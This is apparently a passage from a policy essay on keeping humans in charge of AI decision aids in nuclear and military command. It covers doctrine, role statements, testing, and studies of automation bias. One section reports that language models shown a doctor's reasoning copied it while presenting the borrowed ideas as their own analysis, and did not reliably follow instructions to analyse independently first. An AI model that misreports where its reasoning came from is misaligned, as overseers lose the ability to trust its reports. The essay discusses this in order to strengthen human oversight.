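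A government could give better evidence that its officers do more than approve the machine's output by releasing records of how long they take, what other sources they consult and which alarms they reject. But releasing them would be foolish, because an enemy could use them too. If the records showed that officers always dismiss a report of fewer than ten missiles, for the reason Petrov gave in 1983, an enemy would know to begin an attack with fewer than ten. No government has explained how it would deal with this problem, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has said how the latest agreement will work.

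Unverified pledges can still have an effect at home, where secrecy is less of an obstacle. American legislators can question a general in a closed hearing about the promise he made in an open one, and an officer who objects to an unreviewed machine summary can point to the policy on "informing" decisions. The nuclear-armed states also seem to think that words have consequences. Mennesson and Harjani interpret these states' opposition to a non-binding resolution as a sign that they feared the expectations it might create, though some may simply have disliked its opening call for the elimination of nuclear weapons.

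Rivals may learn more from accidents than from inspections. If a false alarm puts one side's bombers on alert, the other will want to know why, and could ask through the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September. The answer could still be a lie, but the side that asked could check parts of it against satellite data and intercepted signals, which it cannot do with a general promise about human control.

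## How could doctrine decide which role an AI aid may have?

Doctrine, the written guidance on how a military does its work, could define the role of every AI aid before anyone relies on it. Existing pledges do not settle what role AI may have in preparing assessments and options. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. A command could write such safeguards for its own staff without waiting for an agreement.

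In *Trust but Verify: The Character, Competence, & Control of Large Language Models*, Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, writes that there is no doctrine yet for fighting wars with large language models. Perry suggests judging them as commanders judge junior lieutenants, who are capable but need constant evaluation. By that comparison, a model that writes excellent summaries should not be given war planning on that basis alone, and a new version of a model should have to earn trust from the beginning, as a replacement lieutenant does.

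### What the main proposals would change

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes one set of tests for AI in the American nuclear enterprise. Strategic Command would write them with the agency that maintains the warheads, the research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices. The Pentagon's digital and AI office would then run them with Strategic Command. Testers would measure how often a model produces false statements when given data similar to what it would process in service. They would also watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, and attack the system to see how the attack affects the model's output and its users' performance.

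DARPA and the digital office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the group of senior officials that endorses nuclear requirements and approves trade-offs. That would involve AI specialists before the Pentagon buys a system. But the memo sets no pass mark, and testers can count falsehoods only where they know the truth, so they cannot test forecasts of a rival's next move this way.

Fail-safe reviews would cover the whole nuclear system instead of one model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews that guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Williams points out that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment stays central and that engineers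 can adequately test the technology. AI may undermine all three assumptions. Reviewers might find, for instance, that an ordinary intelligence tool has begun to feed nuclear warning although nobody decided that it should. A supplier can update a model several times between reviews, so someone inside the command would still have to track the changes.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, make four recommendations, mostly with conventional targeting in mind:

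- Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision aids. A named person would be accountable for each engagement, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The Pentagon would keep readable records of the model's reasoning, and lawyers would review the aid as a "means or method of warfare".
- Fund research into testing and security, including simulated "military ranges" that put aids under time pressure and in crises that could escalate.
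- Set purchasing standards, so that aids resist manipulation and reliably follow their commanders' intent.
- Train operators, commanders and technicians to recognise how the aids fail.

Extending the directive would change the most, because it now does not cover most headquarters software. It would also take a lot of staff time. If a command strikes 400 targets a day and reviews each one for ten minutes at each of three stages, the reviews take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts. A command without those people would have to strike fewer targets or review them carelessly.

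These proposals would make aids safer, but they mostly leave open which jobs an aid should have. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) addresses that question more directly. It reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists and offers policy options, which the participants did not individually endorse. One option is to start with maintenance, logistics and sorting images, and to build "firebreaks" so that a tool brought in for one of these jobs could not move to a riskier one without new review, testing and authorisation.

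### Reliability or fit?

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, Pfaff (2026) argues that a reliability score is the right basis for trusting a machine to classify vehicles or summarise information, but not to write plans or predict an enemy's behaviour. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. A plan's outcome may not show how good the plan was, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data.

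For mysteries, Pfaff would have commanders judge how well the whole team of people and machines fits its environment, in three respects:

- Representational fit: the team detects and presents what matters. Example: the map shows that a bridge is down before anyone plans a route across it.
- Inferential fit: the team produces plausible explanations that suit the context. Example: it considers that the enemy may have withdrawn to regroup as well as to surrender.
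- Output and adaptive fit: the explanations support timely decisions, and feedback corrects them. Example: when the enemy counterattacks, the staff drops the idea that it was surrendering.

A division that makes forecasts every day could learn a lot this way. But Pfaff's method depends on repeated cycles of decision and feedback, and he compares a successful team to a predator that doesn't have to catch everything it chases. A nuclear command may get to make only one decision. Fit therefore helps explain why a good test score is not enough for judging a rival's intentions, but it does not supply the missing evidence. A staff could also mistake smooth cooperation for good fit when nobody has been challenging the machine.

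### Mapping escalation without choosing

Some writers would give AI a role in thinking about nuclear escalation but no role in the decision itself. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that AI's value lies in mapping the paths a crisis could take, not in predicting which one it will take. Keay gave a language model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then ran scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times. In these runs, nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose the regional war, well before its state was in danger. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and decisive victories were rare.

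Keay reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the model's reading material included lessons from war games. The share of runs that end in nuclear use reflects the model and its material, and real leaders may behave differently. A map can still be useful without any percentages. Suppose one run shows a strike on an air-defence radar leading to nuclear use, because the enemy also relied on that radar to warn of nuclear attack. The staff may have missed this, and an analyst can check whether the radar really has both jobs.

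*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), written at the Heritage Foundation, also proposes that people keep the decision but would have the model do much more. In Peters's example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20% of no response, 10% of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2% of one on Hawaii. Peters would also have it calculate which American nuclear strike is most likely to end a war and which is most likely to provoke a full-scale response.

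Nobody could test these numbers, because no such crisis has ever happened and a few would not be enough. The model's total for a nuclear response is 12%, but if the true figure were 30%, five such crises in a row would still pass without nuclear use about 17% of the time. Attaching percentages like these to strike options also ranks them, even if the commander treats the ranking as "a single input". Peters may be right that refusing to use models that predict better than people would be irresponsible, but nobody has shown that any model does so for nuclear war. Doctrine could let a model list pathways and the evidence for each, but forbid it to attach a probability that nobody can check. Officers would then have to decide which pathways deserve attention, which is slower and leaves room for their own mistakes.

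### Before the officer's own assessment, or after it?

An aid can give its answer before or after the officer forms a view, or separately. The best evidence on these arrangements comes from medicine and aviation, so it can suggest one for a command but can't show that it would work there.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 veterinary radiologists on 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's verdicts together with the X-ray, while others recorded their own answers first. When the AI flagged a problem, 71% of the verdicts in the first group agreed with it, compared with 65% in the second. On the problems that experts find easiest to agree about, the two groups scored as follows:

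| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's verdict at once | 96% correct | 62% correct |
| Answered first | 94% correct | 66% correct |

These gaps are small, and the one for wrong advice could easily be chance. More strikingly, radiologists who had answered first changed only 5% of the answers on which the AI disagreed with them. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) similarly reports that experts who decide first are less likely to use an AI's advice, even when the AI is more accurate. A command that always has its officers decide before consulting the aid may find that they ignore its advice.

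*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging trial, in which 70 doctors were given difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with conventional resources alone. The order made no statistically significant difference. When the AI went second, its advice raised the doctors' scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. These doctors may have used the advice more than the radiologists did because the AI wrote out where its view differed from theirs and criticised both, while the radiologists saw only a verdict and a confidence figure.

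In both experiments, the AI working alone scored at least as well as the people it was helping. It makes sense for an aid like that to give its answer first, as long as its rare errors are not disastrous. Nobody knows whether any aid is better than an experienced officer at reading a rival's intentions, so for that task the officer should write down a view before seeing the aid's.

### Information without a recommendation

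An aid can also help throughout a task without recommending anything. In aviation, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 professional pilots decide where to divert a flight. In one scenario, the system recommended Hanover but did not take account of heavy traffic there. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

| Support | Pilots who made the mistake |
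|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations in the emergency | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints about nearby airports | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant. Hints also influenced some pilots, who avoided airports where the system marked slightly wet runways in red, even though they considered the runways safe. Of the eight pilots who received only recommendations, two thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

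Watch staff could use continuous support in much the same way. During quiet weeks, an aid could show them which missile bases are holding exercises and which satellites are out of service. When an alarm sounds, they would already know what is normal and would not need the aid to interpret the alarm.

### Working in parallel

In principle, the best way to keep an officer and an aid from influencing each other is to have them assess the same reports separately. Everett and colleagues tried to keep the assessments separate in their trial, even when the doctor went first, by telling the model to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers. The model did not do this reliably. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not.

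Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 medical cases. When a model was given the reasoning of a doctor who had missed the right diagnosis, it became less likely to include that diagnosis, by 5.4 percentage points on average and 29.8 for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5 was less affected when it had more time to reason, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such pattern. Newer models may be less affected, but a headquarters need not depend on that. It can withhold the officer's view from the model, store both answers, and have someone other than the officer compare them.

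If the model's answer borrows from the officer's, a commander who sees them agree would count one opinion twice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want readable records of a model's reasoning, but these might not reveal the borrowing, because the models in the medical study presented borrowed ideas as their own analysis. Even answers produced separately can share an error if both rely on the same faulty report.

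### An aid that must object

A challenger, or devil's advocate, argues against whatever option the staff prefers. People often do this badly, and *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which they struggled to argue for views they did not hold. Software can produce the argument every time, without a junior officer having to risk antagonizing a superior. The paper also cites an experiment in which an AI challenger improved teams' predictions of risk under certain conditions, but notes that such research has focused on questions with checkable answers.

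*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI in a task where 140 members of the public sorted news items into business, entertainment or politics. After they answered, the AI either recommended an answer, gave evidence for and against every answer, or argued against their choice. The task was easy, and people got about 80% right without help.

| | AI that is right 90% of the time | AI that is right 65% of the time |
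|---|---|---|
| Most accurate final answers | Recommending | Setting out evidence |
| Compared with recommending, the challenger led to | More wrong answers when the AI was right | Fewer wrong answers when the AI was wrong |

With the weaker AI, the advantage of setting out evidence was statistically significant only in comparison with the challenger role. The best role therefore seems to depend on how good the aid is, and a command often does not know how good its aid is on strategic questions. Setting out evidence for every option is probably the safer default, since the staff can check the evidence.

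If an AI challenger always objects, its objection is no evidence that the staff is wrong, and only the content of its argument can help. The problem is worse in a nuclear crisis, where the favoured option may be to wait and the challenger would then have to make the case for striking. Doctrine could require the aid to argue against every option, including doing nothing, so that a president does not hear a polished case only against restraint.

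### A role statement for a summariser

A command could record these choices in a role statement, a page that staff complete before an aid enters service. The example below, including its numbers, is invented. It covers a language model that summarises reports for a strategic command's watch staff, who monitor events around the clock.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question answered | What do the past six hours' reports contain about each subject, and where do they disagree? |
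| Uses forbidden | Judging a rival's intentions, estimating the chance of attack, recommending action, or counting as a source in an attack-warning conference |
| Tests passed, and on what cases | 1,000 sets of old reports, including 300 from crises and exercises and 100 with planted falsehoods. Analysts compared each summary with the originals and found no missing warning |
| Who sees the output, and when | Watch analysts, every six hours. Urgent reports go straight to an analyst in the original. Nobody higher up sees a summary until an analyst has checked and signed it |
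| What happens on disagreement | The analyst opens the original, which overrides the summary. If two analysts read it differently, the watch commander gets both readings |
| Sources shared with other inputs | The same intercepts and satellite reports that feed Maven and the morning briefing. Agreement among the three does not count as confirmation |
| When staff switch it off | The supplier changes the model, a daily check finds a missing warning, reports exceed the tested volume, or staff suspect planted reports |
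| What replaces it | Six analysts who read by hand in order of priority and practise this once a month |

By the rule for perfect records, the 1,000 successes in the test line are compatible with a missing warning in up to one summary in 333, or about one every twelve weeks at four summaries a day. The 300 sets from crises and exercises are compatible with a higher rate of up to one in 100, or one every 25 days. Urgent reports therefore go to a person in their original form.

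The analyst's signature matters because a fluent summary can hide doubts. Shanahan, quoted by the Arms Control Association, warned that AI combining many sources "may create false confidence" in leaders' picture of events. If one intercept indicates that missiles "may" have moved, the analyst should make sure the summary keeps that word.

The last line requires the command to state what it would lose if the model failed. Suppose 4,000 reports arrive in an eight-hour shift and an analyst needs two minutes to read each. Six analysts can read 1,440 of them, or 36%. The command can hire more analysts or accept that the rest will wait, but it should decide before the model fails.

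### Promoting the same model

After a year of good results, a commander asks the same model to rank three responses to a rival's missile movements. Under the firebreak rule, the staff must complete a new role statement even though nobody has changed the software.

| Line | Can the staff fill it in? |
|---|---|
| Question answered | Only if the leader has said how to weigh an ally's survival, civilian deaths and the risk of a wider war |
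| Uses forbidden | On paper. A ban on recommending action means little when the output has a first choice |
| Tests passed, and on what cases | No. The 1,000 sets of reports tested summaries |
| Who sees the output, and when | Yes |
| What happens on disagreement | Only by rank. The commander can overrule the model, but there is no original to open |
| Sources shared with other inputs | Yes, but the list now includes the model's own summaries |
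| When staff switch it off | For updates and obvious faults. Nobody can measure how often a ranking is wrong |
| What replaces it | Yes, the staff's own comparison of the options |

Better testing would solve only part of the problem, because testing for feasibility and consistency does not identify which option leads to the best outcome. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises are crucial but not enough.

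The shared sources are easy to list, but they create a new danger, because an officer who checked the ranking against the model's summary would not notice if the summary had left out a report of a military exercise.

Human advisers have no such test record either, so doctrine need not ban the model from the discussion. Where the staff cannot complete a line, doctrine could limit the model to a smaller role for which they can. In this case, the model could check fuel and timing, list consequences with a source for each, and argue against all three responses, while people would rank them.

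The software also needs to support the rule. An analyst who has just received a summary can type "so what should we do?" into the same chat window. A tool that accepts only reports and returns only summaries would prevent this. If a chat window is necessary, the command should at least log such questions so that it notices when the model's role has begun to change.

### What the limits would cost

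Restricting roles would slow some decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors took an average of 57 seconds longer per case when they answered before the AI, though this difference could have been due to chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. A 92-second delay would use up more than a fifth of the seven minutes that Blair's schedule gives a president. The president should therefore not have to complete the procedure during an attack. Staff can settle most of the role statement in peacetime. Preparation can also save time. In the most urgent scenario in the aviation study, pilots who had received hints all along and then a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster than those who received only the recommendation, although the evidence was borderline.

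A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that delay can also be useful, because slower human channels, such as diplomacy, can calm a crisis. This is a good argument for crises that last days, but it doesn't help an air-defence crew that has only seconds to act.

It is harder to prevent staff from complying only on paper. They may copy last year's entries, and analysts may sign summaries without opening the original reports. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials report regularly on their AI tools and that independent auditors check their practices. An auditor could pick signed summaries at random and check the logs to see whether the analyst had opened the original reports. If analysts fail to open them for half their summaries, a sample of ten will almost certainly reveal it. If they fail to do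 so for a tenth, a sample of ten would miss the problem 35% of the time, but a sample of 30 would miss it only 4% of the time. The auditors would need access to secret systems, which a command may resist. Logs also can't show whether an analyst who opened a report actually read it.

Strict rules will keep some useful tools out of service. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could improve planning, predictive maintenance and nuclear surety, meaning the safety, security and control of the weapons. Keay adds that refusing to use AI as an analytical tool is itself a risk, because leaders would rely on fewer scenarios. Role statements should be a small burden in maintenance, where results are easy to check. For escalation, a command can use a model in exercises and research but keep its output out of live decisions. Some good aids would still be delayed for years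 while evidence is gathered, and people could die from mistakes those aids would have prevented. Strict rules are still justified where one bad recommendation could start a nuclear war, but probably not for scheduling repairs.

Finally, a rival may accept no such limits. In a conventional war, a side that reviews every target may lose to one that doesn't, so doctrine should allow fast aids a large role in tasks where testing has shown they work. Speed matters less in a nuclear decision if a country's forces can survive an attack and respond later. A rival that follows untested rankings may also make its own disastrous mistakes faster, which endangers both sides but is not a reason to copy it. A harder problem arises if the rival's untested aid gives better strategic advice than any human staff. A command that restricts its own aid would then be at a disadvantage, and might not find out until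 the crisis was over. It can reduce this risk by continuing to test such aids in exercises and giving them larger roles when the results justify it.
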